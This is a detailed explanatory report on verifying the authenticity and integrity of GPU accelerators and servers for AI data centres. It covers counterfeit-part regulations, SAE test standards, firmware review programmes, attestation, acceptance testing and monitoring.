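The other explanation is that trojans exist and nobody has found them. Very few people are looking, because a proper search destroys the chip, takes days for each square millimetre and requires files that the maker keeps secret. Companies that dissect rivals' chips usually want to understand the design, and would probably not notice one XOR cell where the designer had intended an XNOR. A dormant trojan causes no failures to investigate, and if one activated, the owner would probably blame a software bug or a faulty chip.

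Small trojans could have gone unnoticed because detection is weak, but that is not evidence that anyone has made them. If attackers often added large circuits to commercial chips, or used them often enough to cause visible damage, somebody would probably have found an example in two decades. The lack of known cases is therefore evidence against widespread crude trojans, but it is almost no evidence against a few swapped cells in a chip meant for a single government's targets. An AI company that doesn't expect a major state to attack it can reasonably treat trojans as a remote risk and concentrate on its firmware. A company that does expect such an attack cannot dismiss trojans this way, because the available tests would probably miss a well-made one.

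## What laws, standards and outside reviews require of sellers and makers

The strictest US rules on counterfeit electronics apply to companies that sell to the Department of Defense (DoD). A private company that buys GPUs for its own data centre gets similar protection only if it writes similar terms into its contracts.

### Defence purchasing rules

DoD puts two clauses on counterfeit parts into its contracts. One of them, *252.246-7008 Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), sets the order in which a contractor may look for a part:

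1. The contractor must first try the original manufacturer, its authorised suppliers, or sellers that get the part only from them.
2. If the part is out of production and none of these has it in stock, the contractor may use another supplier it has vetted, but then takes responsibility for the part's authenticity.
3. If the contractor has to buy anywhere else, or cannot confirm that a part is unused, it must promptly notify DoD in writing and have the part inspected and tested.

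The clause covers GPU cards because its definition of an electronic part includes circuit assemblies. During a shortage, a contractor could probably still buy GPUs from a broker, but it would have to tell DoD and test the cards. A contractor that is neither the maker nor an authorised supplier must also trace each part to the original manufacturer, or test the part if it can't.

The other clause, *252.246-7007 Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), requires a permanent anti-counterfeiting programme that covers 12 areas, including staff training, inspection and tracking of parts. A contractor that suspects a part is counterfeit must report it to DoD and to a shared government-industry database, and must keep it out of the supply chain. The contractor may not return the part to the seller unless tests show that it is authentic. A private AI company can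 return a suspect card for a refund without telling anyone else, and the seller can then offer it to another customer.

If a contractor's programme is inadequate, DoD can withhold payments or disapprove the contractor's purchasing system. DoD can also refuse to reimburse the cost of counterfeit parts and of the work to replace them.

DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, in force since 1 February 2026, keeps both clauses. The rule on sources applies to contractors of any size. The programme requirement applies only to companies under the Cost Accounting Standards, which govern how large contractors record costs, and to their subcontractors. DoD leaves this requirement out of contracts reserved for small businesses. The standards generally exempt sales of commercial products, so a server builder that sells standard machines directly to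 DoD may not need the full programme. *The FAR Is Being Rewritten*, a guide by the consultancy USFCR, describes a rise in the threshold for the standards to $35 million per contract, which would exempt more companies.

The clauses are weaker on tampering. In 2015, DoD proposed removing embedded software and firmware from the definition of an electronic part, and the current definition mentions neither. It is therefore unclear whether a genuine GPU with rewritten firmware counts as counterfeit under DoD's rules. The definition of a counterfeit part also covers only parts that someone has "knowingly" misrepresented, although contractors must report a part as soon as they have reason to suspect it is counterfeit.

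### The SAE standards

DoD's clauses do not specify which tests to run. They refer to industry standards, and the best-known ones for counterfeit parts come from SAE International, an engineering organisation that writes standards for the aerospace and car industries. Three of them divide the work:

- AS5553 is for companies that buy parts and build them into equipment. SAE International's *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025) is the latest version, and asks for more precautions where a failure would do more harm.
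- AS6081 is for independent distributors, meaning brokers without the maker's authorisation. SAE International's *AS6081A Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2023) covers how they choose sources, limit the risk of passing on fakes and report the fakes they find.
- AS6171 is for test laboratories. SAE published it in 2016, and SAE International revised it in 2018.

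Companies adopt these standards voluntarily unless a contract requires them. Ignoring AS6081 is not itself illegal, but a broker that does so may lose customers who insist on it. AS6081 defines counterfeits more broadly than DoD does. Its definition, as quoted in ANSI's *What Is AS6081*, includes parts that a seller misrepresents recklessly or negligently, so a broker who never checked a false label could not use ignorance as a defense.

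#### How a laboratory tests a batch

The laboratory first assesses the risk of a batch of parts. *SAE AS6171* (Azarian, 2022) describes how to combine the risk that the supplier has sold a counterfeit, the harm a failed part could do to the product, and the harm a failed product could do. The result puts the batch in one of five tiers, from very low to critical, and higher tiers call for more tests.

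Azarian, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, gives an example plan for complex chips of moderate risk. Staff look over every part in the batch, then check a sample more closely for signs that someone has replaced the markings or resurfaced the package. They also measure the sampled parts. X-ray fluorescence, which makes each chemical element give off X-rays of a characteristic energy, identifies the metals and other materials. An X-ray image shows the inside of the package. Staff also run a basic electrical test at room temperature and open some of the packages to inspect the die, which destroys the parts.

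The standard lists 69 defects that can indicate a counterfeit, such as traces of old markings or missing internal wires. If *n* of these defects are relevant to a type of part, and a plan would detect defect *i* with confidence *c*ᵢ, the plan's coverage is

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ.

The target for moderate risk is 65%. Because this is an average, a plan could meet it by always finding 13 out of 20 defects and never finding the other seven. The laboratory must therefore give the customer a list of the defects that its plan would miss or detect with too little confidence. The confidence values are also a weak point. Azarian said the field still needed unbiased data on how well the tests detect fakes of varying quality.

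SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016) warns that "no amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic", and that only an unbroken record of who has held the part can do so. This is sound advice for a voltage regulator but too pessimistic for a GPU that supports attestation.

#### The same tests on a GPU

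AS6171 suits a reel of a thousand chips that cost a few dollars each, because a laboratory can destroy several of them and still deliver nearly the whole batch. Opening three $30,000 GPUs would destroy $90,000 of equipment, and a small buyer might have only eight GPUs.

| Test | What it can show on a small chip | Problem with a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent on the markings | Fresh ink over an older label | Solvent does not remove an engraved code |
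| X-ray fluorescence of the contacts | The wrong metal, or signs of earlier use | On a finished card, the contacts are hidden under the package |
| X-ray image | A missing die or broken internal wires | The cooler and the crowded board obscure the view |
| Opening the package | The maker's markings on the die | It destroys the most expensive part of the server |
| Basic electrical test | Currents or voltages outside the published range | The package has thousands of contacts, and the maker may not publish their ranges |

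Some of these tests are still worth doing. Visual inspection costs little, and an X-ray would immediately reveal a plastic die. A laboratory could also open a card that had already failed, which would provide some evidence about other cards from the same seller. But for a working GPU, attestation and a timed calculation are cheaper than most of the SAE tests and would catch more of the likely frauds.

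SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2016) mainly covers chips with metal legs, other microcircuits and packages that hold several chips, and notes that other components may need additional inspections. A GPU's package arguably falls within that scope, but a complete card does not. In 2022, Azarian's committee was still developing tests for whole assemblies.

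It was also still working on how to test for tampered parts. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), which is used to score test plans, does not cover them, so a high score is not evidence that a plan would find a hardware trojan. One test under development would reconstruct a chip's circuit from the physical part and analyse it for unwanted behaviour. For an accelerator, this test would have the same cost and scale problems as electron microscopy.

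### Federal guidance and parts lists

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes two guides that apply to accelerators. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161), last fully revised in 2022, is for organisations that buy equipment. It recommends that senior managers set a policy on supplier risk, programme managers apply it, and technical staff check individual systems. The recommended measures include inspecting components for tampering, training staff to recognise counterfeits, and tracking equipment that is away for repair.

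White House policy requires US federal agencies to follow this guidance. Private companies have to follow it only if a customer writes it into a contract. NIST cannot fine anyone for neglecting it, but an agency that does so can expect criticism from its auditors.

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, or SP 800-193, dates from 2018 and is addressed mainly to makers. It sets three duties for a computer's firmware:

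- **Protect.** The device accepts only updates with a valid signature, and nothing can get around that check.
- **Detect.** The device notices when its firmware or important settings have changed without permission.
- **Recover.** The device can restore firmware and settings from a copy that an attacker cannot alter.

The iLOBleed implant, which blocked updates and faked version numbers, shows why a maker needs all three. A separate root of trust that rewrote the flash chip from a protected copy would probably have removed the implant. Recovery would not fix a mistake like the one in EDK II, because the protected copy would contain the same mistake until the maker replaced that copy.

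SP 800-193 is also voluntary, and NIST does not certify products against it. A maker can advertise its server as compliant without having an outsider test it.

A hardware bill of materials lists a product's physical components and their suppliers. In September 2023, CISA published a voluntary framework for these lists that provides a common way to name components and suggests which details to share for which purpose. If investigators found a bad batch of voltage regulators, an operator with these lists could identify the affected servers in minutes, instead of having to ask every supplier or open the machines. But the list is only the seller's statement and does not show that the delivered server contains those parts, which a signed platform certificate is meant to do.

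### The European Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest law on the security of hardware products. It applies to companies that make, import or distribute almost any product with software or a data connection for the EU market, including servers, GPUs and their firmware. It became law in December 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages.

Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and it must also inform affected users. These duties cover products that were already on the market by that date, so if attackers exploited another BMC flaw like the one in MegaRAC, the maker would have to report it even if the affected servers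 were installed years ago.

Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to:

- sell products without known exploitable flaws
- protect firmware against unauthorised changes
- check the security of components they buy from other companies
- provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

They will also have to keep a list of the product's software components, but not its hardware components. Authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a product. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

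The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is aimed more at careless makers than at counterfeiters. Importers must check that a product carries the required mark and documents, but a counterfeiter can forge both. The Act may have more effect on rebuilt cards, because anyone who substantially modifies a product and then sells it takes on the maker's duties. A workshop that doubled the memory of RTX 4090s and sold them in Europe might have to provide years of security updates.

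### The US Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat smuggling. As introduced, the bill would bar the export of advanced chips that have no way of verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or been tampered with.

The bill does not require makers to prove to buyers that a chip is genuine. It could still help buyers indirectly. A location check works only if the chip can prove its identity, so makers might add identity keys to models that lack them. But the location check would face the same forwarding problem as attestation.

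### Caliptra

Each chipmaker has traditionally designed its own root of trust and kept the design secret. In 2022, Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA introduced a shared alternative, Caliptra, through the Open Compute Project, where data-centre operators and suppliers share hardware designs. Caliptra is a block of circuits, with its own firmware, that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip such as a processor or accelerator. Anyone can read its circuit descriptions and source code.

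Caliptra starts from a secret in the chip's fuses that is different in every chip. Its permanent start-up code runs first and derives an identity key from that secret. It then checks the signature on the next piece of Caliptra firmware and measures it. If *s*ᵢ is the secret at one stage and *m* is the next piece of firmware, the following stage receives

*s*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ᵢ, *H*(*m*)),

where *H* is a hash function and *F* is a function that is impractical to reverse. Later firmware never receives the earlier secret, and altered firmware ends up with different keys, as on an H100. Caliptra also records measurements of the rest of the chip's firmware and signs them for a verifier.

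An open design makes it harder for a maker to hide a backdoor in the root of trust, but it does not prove that a finished chip matches the design. Confirming that would take the kind of microscopy that has not been tried on an accelerator. A chipmaker can also connect a sound Caliptra block incorrectly, for example by letting another processor start before Caliptra has checked its firmware. Tetrel's web page *Open Compute Project* describes an audit that a company must pass before it can use the Caliptra trademark. Tetrel is a security laboratory that sells such reviews. A company that fails the audit can still sell the chip without the trademark.

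A chipmaker's support for the Caliptra project does not show that a particular accelerator contains Caliptra. A buyer who wants to know should ask for the trademark audit of that exact model.

### Outside reviews of firmware

Large cloud companies used to hire their own experts to review a supplier's firmware, and kept the results to themselves. A chipmaker with five such customers might have to show its source code to five sets of reviewers. In 2023, Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project to launch the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), a programme in which one review can serve every customer.

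The maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, explain the process from the point of view of NCC Group, one of the approved laboratories. The maker hands over internal documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The reviewer first lists who might attack the device and how, then looks for weaknesses at one of three levels:

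- **Scope 1** covers flaws that an attacker could use to break into a component. Reviewers read the source code and look for faulty signature checks, built-in passwords and debugging functions that the maker forgot to remove.
- **Scope 2** adds the boundaries between the device's parts. In one product, NCC Group found that the boundary between the main system and a new protected area was unclear enough for one to attack the other.
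- **Scope 3** adds physical attacks. In another product, the laboratory disturbed the main chip's operation to try to get past secure boot, and showed in a short time that such an attack was plausible.

Scope 3 is the most expensive review and the most relevant to the supply chain, because people in warehouses and repair shops can touch the device. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends that reviewers both examine the circuit description and carry out physical tests. The programme lets a maker choose a different scope for each part, so a GPU's root of trust might get a Scope 3 review while its other processors get only Scope 2.

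After the review, the maker fixes what it can and the laboratory checks the repairs. Each new production version of the firmware needs another review, which can focus on the changes.

#### What the public gets to read

The maker receives a detailed report, normally under a confidentiality agreement, and the public gets a much shorter one. According to the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the public report names the maker and the device, describes the scope of the review, identifies the firmware by its hash, and lists each flaw with a severity score and a brief summary. The laboratory signs this file so that readers can detect any changes.

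If the device measures its firmware in the same way, an operator can use the hash in the short report and attestation to confirm that a GPU is running exactly the version the laboratory reviewed. Attestation alone cannot reveal a hidden function in firmware that the maker itself has signed. An independent reviewer with the source code might find one, so combining the two would partly fill that gap.

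However, Kondziela and colleagues write that the laboratory publishes nothing unless the maker explicitly requests it. A maker that dislikes the result can keep it private, but then cannot claim the programme's endorsement. The rules also let a maker leave out flaws that take a long time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, calls the short reports "unredacted", which is too generous because makers can leave out these flaws.

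S.A.F.E. has no pass mark, so a device can be endorsed despite known flaws, and buyers have to read the list of them. The reviewing laboratory also works for the company whose product it examines, which gives it a reason to be lenient. The Open Compute Project tries to limit this by putting new laboratories on probation for a year and requiring them to reapply for approval every one to three years. It can suspend a laboratory for poor work, such as endorsing firmware with a built-in password, and it bars laboratories that the maker controls.

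#### Which products reviewers have covered

AMD's Instinct MI300X is the only accelerator named in Microsoft's 2023 announcement. Bryankel describes AMD as one of the first companies to "prototype" publishing a short report, but does not say that AMD had published one. The same announcement lists a completed report for an SK hynix storage drive. NCC Group reviewed Caliptra's permanent code and firmware and published its full report. Full publication is easier for an open-source project because it has no secret code to protect.

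AMI reports that the community editions of its UEFI and BMC firmware completed reviews in 2024. Those reviews do not automatically cover the commercial editions that many servers run. Their value also depends on which code the reviewers examined. AMI's UEFI edition builds on EDK II, whose network-booting flaw came to light two years after the reviews, so the reviewers either missed the flaw or did not examine that part of the code.

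A buyer cannot assume that a well-known accelerator has had a public review. The buyer should look for a public report on the exact model and firmware version and, if there is none, ask the maker for the confidential report.

#### Minimum requirements

In January 2026, the Open Compute Project added minimum requirements called S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes the test company Keysight's review service, lists some of them. Firmware must carry post-quantum signatures and block rollback to older versions, and a root of trust must measure it for attestation. Accelerators must also meet requirements for memory and for the root of trust, including protection against physical interference. Caliptra is the preferred root of trust for complete machines, but others are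 acceptable.

Memory modules have a small chip that stores their speed and capacity. One rule requires the maker to either protect this chip against rewriting or clear it each time the machine starts. Write protection would stop an intruder from changing the details later, but it would not stop a counterfeiter from writing false ones before selling the module.

Makers declare whether they comply, and S.A.F.E. reviewers check the declarations. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure. No law requires makers to take part, so the main pressure comes from cloud companies that buy in very large quantities. A firm that orders 20 servers can read the published reports but is unlikely to persuade NVIDIA to commission a new one.

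### Gaps for private AI data centres

The DoD clauses apply when parts are sold to the military. A contractor that supplies GPU servers to a military laboratory has to comply, but an AI company that buys the same servers to train commercial models does not. A cloud provider that rents GPU time to DoD probably does not have to comply either, because it keeps the hardware and sells only its use. Fraud and trademark law still apply to anyone who sells a counterfeit, and Onur Aksoy received a long prison sentence for doing so, but these laws do not require buyers to check for counterfeits.

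The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud and data-centre companies above a certain size to manage security risks from their suppliers, and national authorities can fine those that do not. The directive largely lets companies choose which checks to make. A data centre that a company runs only for its own use does not count as a data-centre service, so an AI developer with its own site may fall outside that part of the directive.

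The rules also rely heavily on where a part came from. DoD directs contractors to authorised suppliers first, and SAE International does not apply AS6171 to parts that come directly from a trustworthy authorised supplier. This is a sensible defence against counterfeits, most of which enter through brokers, but a poor one against an intelligence agency that opens a genuine shipment on its way to the buyer, as the leaked National Security Agency document described. The invoice and the maker's records would be correct, and these rules would not require the buyer to test the machine.

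## What buyers and operators do, from order to disposal

Few laws require a private AI company to test the accelerators it buys, so it has to protect itself through its contracts and its own checks. Suppose a company orders 10,000 accelerators, which arrive in 1,250 servers with eight in each. Government agencies have published advice on testing ordinary servers, and server makers supply tools for this, but the company has to add most of the accelerator checks itself.

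### The seller and the contract

Manufacturers and their authorised server builders are the safest sellers, because the goods pass through fewer hands and the maker can confirm each sale. In a shortage, though, an authorised seller may quote a delivery date many months away while a reseller has stock. Not every buyer will wait, since a late product can cost a company more than a few bad cards would. A company that buys from a reseller can demand records that trace each unit to the maker, test every unit instead of a sample, and withhold payment until they pass. It can also keep the units away from its most valuable model weights.

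The US National Security Agency's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends a contract clause under which every device must pass an acceptance test and the buyer returns any that fail. It also advises buyers to order two things the test needs. One is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and measurements and is often optional on servers. The other is a platform certificate, the factory's signed list of the server's components, which some makers also treat as optional. The factory creates the certificate while it builds the server, so a buyer who forgets to order one may not be able to get it later. A reseller that changes the hardware, for example by adding memory, should supply a signed record of the change, called a delta certificate.

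Returning a server is sensible if it merely arrived with the wrong settings, but returning a suspected counterfeit lets the seller resell it. For suspected counterfeits, the contract could instead promise a refund and let the buyer keep the unit as evidence. Few sellers would agree to that for a $30,000 accelerator, so a compromise is to leave the unit with an independent laboratory until both sides have seen its test results.

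### The serial list and the journey

The manufacturer should send the buyer a list of serial numbers directly, separately from the goods. Someone who swaps a card in a warehouse can copy its label, as the alleged smugglers did with their dummy servers, but cannot add a new number to a list the buyer already has.

The list is more useful if it includes identifiers that the buyer can read electronically. In a January 2026 white paper, Dell describes a service that reports the network addresses of a server's BMC and first network port along with the server's service tag. The buyer can block any machine whose address is not on the list. This would catch mix-ups and careless swaps, but a determined attacker can copy a network address. The certificate for a GPU's identity key would be much stronger evidence, because an attacker who copied the certificate would still lack the key.

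Dell also says it uses tamper-evident packaging, cargo locks and seals, fits tracking devices to selected shipments, and audits the cameras, guards and alarms at suppliers' sites. It gives no figures for how often somebody opened a shipment or how often its staff noticed. A thief can replace a broken seal with a new one, so the buyer should compare the seal's number with the one the shipper sent separately. The buyer should also ask which trackers to expect, so that staff can investigate any other device they find inside a server.

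### Arrival

Receiving staff photograph the packaging, check the seals and compare the labels with the list. They can open some servers to look for worn screws, traces of old labels, or coolers that do not match. Altered firmware is not visible, so the rest of the inspection is electronic.

Boyens, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, built and tested electronic acceptance checks at NIST with help from several computer makers. This guide, also known as NIST SP 1800-34, and NSA's both recommend testing new machines on an isolated network. Neither covers accelerators. With the accelerator checks added, a reasonable sequence for each server is:

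1. Connect the server to an isolated network and save its firmware measurements as delivered.
2. Reset the BMC's settings, wipe the boot drive and start the server from the buyer's own copy of an operating system.
3. Compare the server's components with its platform certificate.
4. Install current firmware and measure it again.
5. Run attestation on every GPU and record its identity.
6. Run the server at full load for a day or more.
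7. Add the server to the company's inventory, or set it aside for examination.

The buyer should save the measurements before installing new firmware because the installation may erase the only evidence of tampering. The buyer should also isolate the servers from one another, because on a shared test network one compromised server could use the EDK II flaw to infect unpatched neighbours as they boot over the network. The buyer can avoid this by giving each server its own connection or by booting it from a disk image through the BMC.

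### Comparing a server with its platform certificate

Dell's Secured Component Verification, one of several such programmes, begins at the factory. Once staff have assembled a server, software collects the identifiers of its components. The server's baseboard management controller (BMC) creates a private key, and Dell signs a certificate that contains the identifiers and the matching public key. The server ships with the certificate stored in the BMC.

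The buyer runs a verification program, which first checks that Dell's signature is valid. It then sends the BMC a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer, so nobody can pass by copying a certificate into a different server. If either check fails, the program stops before comparing any components. Otherwise it takes a new inventory and reports anything missing, added or changed.

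Intel's version, Transparent Supply Chain, lets the buyer enter a server's serial number on Intel's website and download the factory record. McConnell, who manages engineering at the Intel facility that signs these records, writes in *Building Trust in Hardware* that the record for a typical laptop includes the processor, memory, main circuit board, power supply and firmware versions. InfusionPoints (2021) reported that HPE added platform certificates with its Gen10 Plus servers. HPE also gives each server an identity key at the factory.

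These programmes have three important gaps for a buyer of accelerators:

- **Most components only state who they are.** The BMC can prove its identity cryptographically, but an ordinary memory module just reports whatever details somebody has stored in it. A counterfeiter who copied the original module's details onto a replacement would produce a perfect match.
- **Some parts report nothing.** A voltage regulator or a small spying circuit soldered to a wire may have no identifier that the inventory program can read.
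- **The accelerators may not be on the list.** A May 2023 user guide from Dell includes plug-in cards but does not name GPUs. A buyer whose GPUs are modules on a shared board should ask whether the certificate records each of them.

SPDM, a standard protocol that lets a server request signed proof of its components' identity and firmware, could close the first gap. The NSA advises buyers to prefer components that support it. Meanwhile, buyers can make their own signed record of each server and its GPUs after the acceptance tests. This record makes later swaps easier to detect, but it cannot reveal anything that happened before delivery.

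### How much outsiders have tested

Boyens and colleagues tested the checks on laptops from several makers, servers from Dell and HPE, and a server built on an Intel board. When they gave Intel's program the factory record of a different machine, and then the wrong platform certificate, both checks failed, as they should have. In another test, they changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine, and the monitoring system detected the change.

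This is good evidence that the tools work together and catch an obvious mismatch. However, no one tried to deceive the tools during the tests, and Boyens and colleagues state that this was not a "red-team exercise" (a simulated attack). They describe the set-up as a prototype and do not report how often the checks would miss a swapped component or reject a good server.

NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021), which Dell paid for, is a deeper review of a single programme. The reviewers read source code and internal documents, and had network access to a running server in a laboratory. They assumed an attacker who gets hold of a server in transit, and concluded that the server's roots of trust make it difficult to compromise the parts that the verification depends on. They also noted that most component makers did not yet offer strong proof of identity.

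Dell left several subjects out of the review, including break-ins at its factories, parts compromised before they reached a factory, and the locks and trackers it uses in shipping. The review therefore supports Dell's claims about the certificate, but not its claims about the whole supply chain. It is also more than five years old, and Dell has changed the product since. According to Dell's *Secured Component Verification (SCV)* documentation page, it released notes for version 2.9.0 in September 2026.

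Other vendor claims have less support. HPE advertises selected servers as built in secured facilities to "the world's toughest security standards", a claim too vague to check. InfusionPoints (2025) praised the start-up checks, continuous firmware checks and automatic recovery in HPE's Gen12 servers, but these features protect the server's own firmware and cannot show that its GPUs are genuine. Intel (2025) says a newer programme of its own provides digital proof of where a processor was made. The programme covers processors for business PCs (Intel, 2026), so it does not help a company that buys AI servers.

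### Firmware and attestation

NCC Group recommends wiping the boot drive and resetting the BMC before running Dell's verification, because somebody could have altered either in transit. Resetting the BMC restores its factory settings but does not replace its firmware, so the buyer should also install firmware downloaded directly from the maker. The iLOBleed implant faked firmware updates, so the buyer should then confirm the installation through the server's root of trust.

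Updating the firmware on a large order is slow but manageable. NVIDIA allows 85 minutes for the host tray of a DGX B200, so updating 1,250 servers one at a time would take about 74 days. Updating them 100 at a time would take less than a day.

The buyer then runs attestation on each GPU, with outside connections closed while the GPU signs its answer. Attestation cannot expose misconduct by NVIDIA itself, but the buyer has to trust the chip's designer anyway, because nobody else can practically inspect the circuits. With attestation, the buyer does not also have to trust every broker, delivery driver and warehouse worker who handled the card.

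Such an exchange is worthwhile for most companies, but much less attractive to a government that suspects NVIDIA of cooperating with a rival state, as Chinese officials have suggested. Buyers can slightly reduce their dependence on the maker by accepting only firmware that an outside laboratory has reviewed, and by keeping copies of the reference values in case the maker's service becomes unavailable.

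### Load tests

Load tests find faults that checking a certificate cannot, such as weak power supplies, bad memory and GPUs that slow down when hot. A buyer with thousands of identical GPUs can run the same calculation on all of them and look for any that give different answers or take longer. The test needs to run long enough for the machines to reach a steady temperature.

Staff should also record all network traffic during the test. Boyens and colleagues describe an imaginary company that puts replacement servers straight into use. It later finds that they are 25% slower than the old ones and are contacting foreign addresses. On an isolated test network, staff would immediately see a server trying to reach an unknown address, and the server could not send anything out. The test would miss malicious code that waited a month before making contact, so the company has to keep monitoring traffic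 after it accepts the servers.

### How many units to test

The NSA suggests that a company may begin by testing a random sample of devices, then test every device once it has automated the process. A sample is not enough when bad units are rare, because it can easily miss them.

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 accelerators are bad. If the buyer tests a random sample of *n* with a perfect test, the chance of finding at least one bad unit is approximately

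*P* = 1 − (1 − *n*/10,000)¹⁰.

| Units tested | Chance of finding at least one bad unit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 2,590 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% |

A sample of 100 would almost certainly expose a seller who had supplied 1,000 bad units, but would probably miss one who had mixed in 10. The odds would be worse if all 10 were in two servers and the buyer tested whole servers. Testing 13 servers, or 104 accelerators, would then have only about a 2% chance of finding any of them. Even if the buyer found one bad unit, nine others would remain, so the buyer would still have to test the rest of the shipment.

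Testing every unit creates a different problem. Suppose a quick test catches 99% of bad units and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It would flag

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 9.9 + 99.9 ≈ 110 units.

About 10 of these 110 units would be bad and 100 good. The buyer should set them all aside and examine them more closely, rather than reject them or accuse the seller of fraud because of a single result. If a full examination takes two days, the 110 units would need 220 days of laboratory time, while all 10,000 would need almost 55 years.

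Thummala and colleagues propose the same division of labour for microcontrollers. A quick test would sort devices into those to accept, hold or send for laboratory analysis, and would leave a record the buyer could use to justify each decision.

The laboratory can also start with cheaper methods, first repeating the quick test with a different server, cable and driver. If the errors were independent, only about one of the 100 good units would fail again. In practice, some would keep failing for the same innocent reason, such as an old driver that does not recognise a factory memory repair. Staff can then read the firmware from outside, take an X-ray image, and open a package only if the evidence justifies destroying it.

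Even with a 99% detection rate, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 10 bad units gets through. With the 93% rate that Thummala and colleagues measured on a microcontroller, the chance rises to about 52%. Nobody has published comparable rates for accelerators, and any such rate would apply only to the faults used to measure it, so a test that catches 99% of re-marked chips may catch no altered circuits.

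The chance that a flagged card is bad depends on its source. If 10 of 200 cards from a broker were bad, the same quick test would flag about 12 cards, 10 of them bad. A flagged card from the broker would have about an 84% chance of being bad, compared with 9% in the larger shipment. A company that mixes both deliveries in one warehouse can no longer tell which figure applies to a flagged card.

### Which check catches which fault

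| Fault | Visual inspection | Platform certificate | GPU attestation | Load, speed and memory tests | Laboratory examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-marked chip | Sometimes | If its identifiers differ from the factory's | Yes, on models that support it | Usually | Yes |
| Used chip sold as new | If it shows wear | If it replaced a listed part | No | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Altered firmware | No | Rarely | Normally, but only on the GPU | Rarely | Usually, by reading the flash chip |
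| Swapped board component | Sometimes | If the part reports a different identifier | No | If it is weak or faulty | Usually, with a genuine board for comparison |
| Altered circuit | No | No | No | Only if the test triggers it | Sometimes, with the design file and by destroying the chip |

If a buyer suspects that a genuine chip sold as new has already been used in a data centre, the best evidence is the maker's sales records, followed by the GPU's error history. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs keep a lasting record of faulty memory rows that they have replaced with spares. Several entries on a supposedly new card would justify questioning the seller, though a lightly used card may have none.

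The BMC, UEFI and network cards need their own firmware checks, because GPU attestation does not cover them. A company worried about altered circuits has to rely on the designer's precautions, or buy from more than one chipmaker so that one altered design cannot affect every machine.

### What cloud companies do

Google, Microsoft and Amazon buy enough hardware to design servers around their own security checks. Google says it vets component suppliers, and it designs its own server boards and Titan security chip. Microsoft developed Cerberus, a security chip that sits between a processor and its flash memory and checks the firmware before the processor can run it. Microsoft shared the design through the Open Compute Project.

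Amazon's Nitro system includes a security chip that prevents the main processor from rewriting the server's firmware. This should prevent the problem that the Cloudborne experiment exposed in rented machines. In 2023, NCC Group reviewed Nitro for Amazon and found no gap in the company's claims that its staff cannot reach customers' data. The review examined the system's design and did not establish whether Amazon would notice a tampered server on delivery.

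All three companies also design AI accelerators, which lets them control more of the supply chain than a company that buys finished servers. Their practices are evidence that hardware checks are possible across very large fleets. But the companies mostly publish descriptions of their designs, and none is known to publish how many arriving machines fail its checks or how many of those turn out to be counterfeit or altered.

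### Small buyers and tenants

A company that buys eight GPUs can test all of them rather than a sample. Its difficulty is the fixed cost of testing equipment and expertise, as the buyer in the *GPU authenticity* thread discovered. The cheapest remedy is to buy a complete server with a platform certificate from an authorised seller, run the maker's verification program and test the GPUs' memory and speed. A company that buys loose cards can ask to watch the seller run attestation before it pays.

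Tenants have fewer options, because a dishonest provider can forward their attestation requests to a GPU elsewhere. A tenant with a large contract can demand the right to send an inspector or to see acceptance records for the machines it will use. Someone who rents one GPU for an afternoon can't make such demands, and should avoid putting valuable weights on a provider's machines if they have no reason to trust that provider.

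The objection that most customers cannot run the full sequence is therefore correct. The large cloud companies partly make up for this by checking hardware for their customers, but the customers have to trust the results.

### Monitoring in use

Firmware may be altered after a server has passed every test, so Boyens and colleagues repeated their comparisons on machines in use and sent any mismatch to a central dashboard, where staff could open an investigation.

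For GPUs, NVIDIA offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. It became generally available in May 2026 at no charge, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). A program on each server collects temperatures, power use, memory errors and connection faults, and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service. On GPU generations that support attestation, the service also runs it daily or on demand. Operators can receive alerts and produce a report on the whole fleet.

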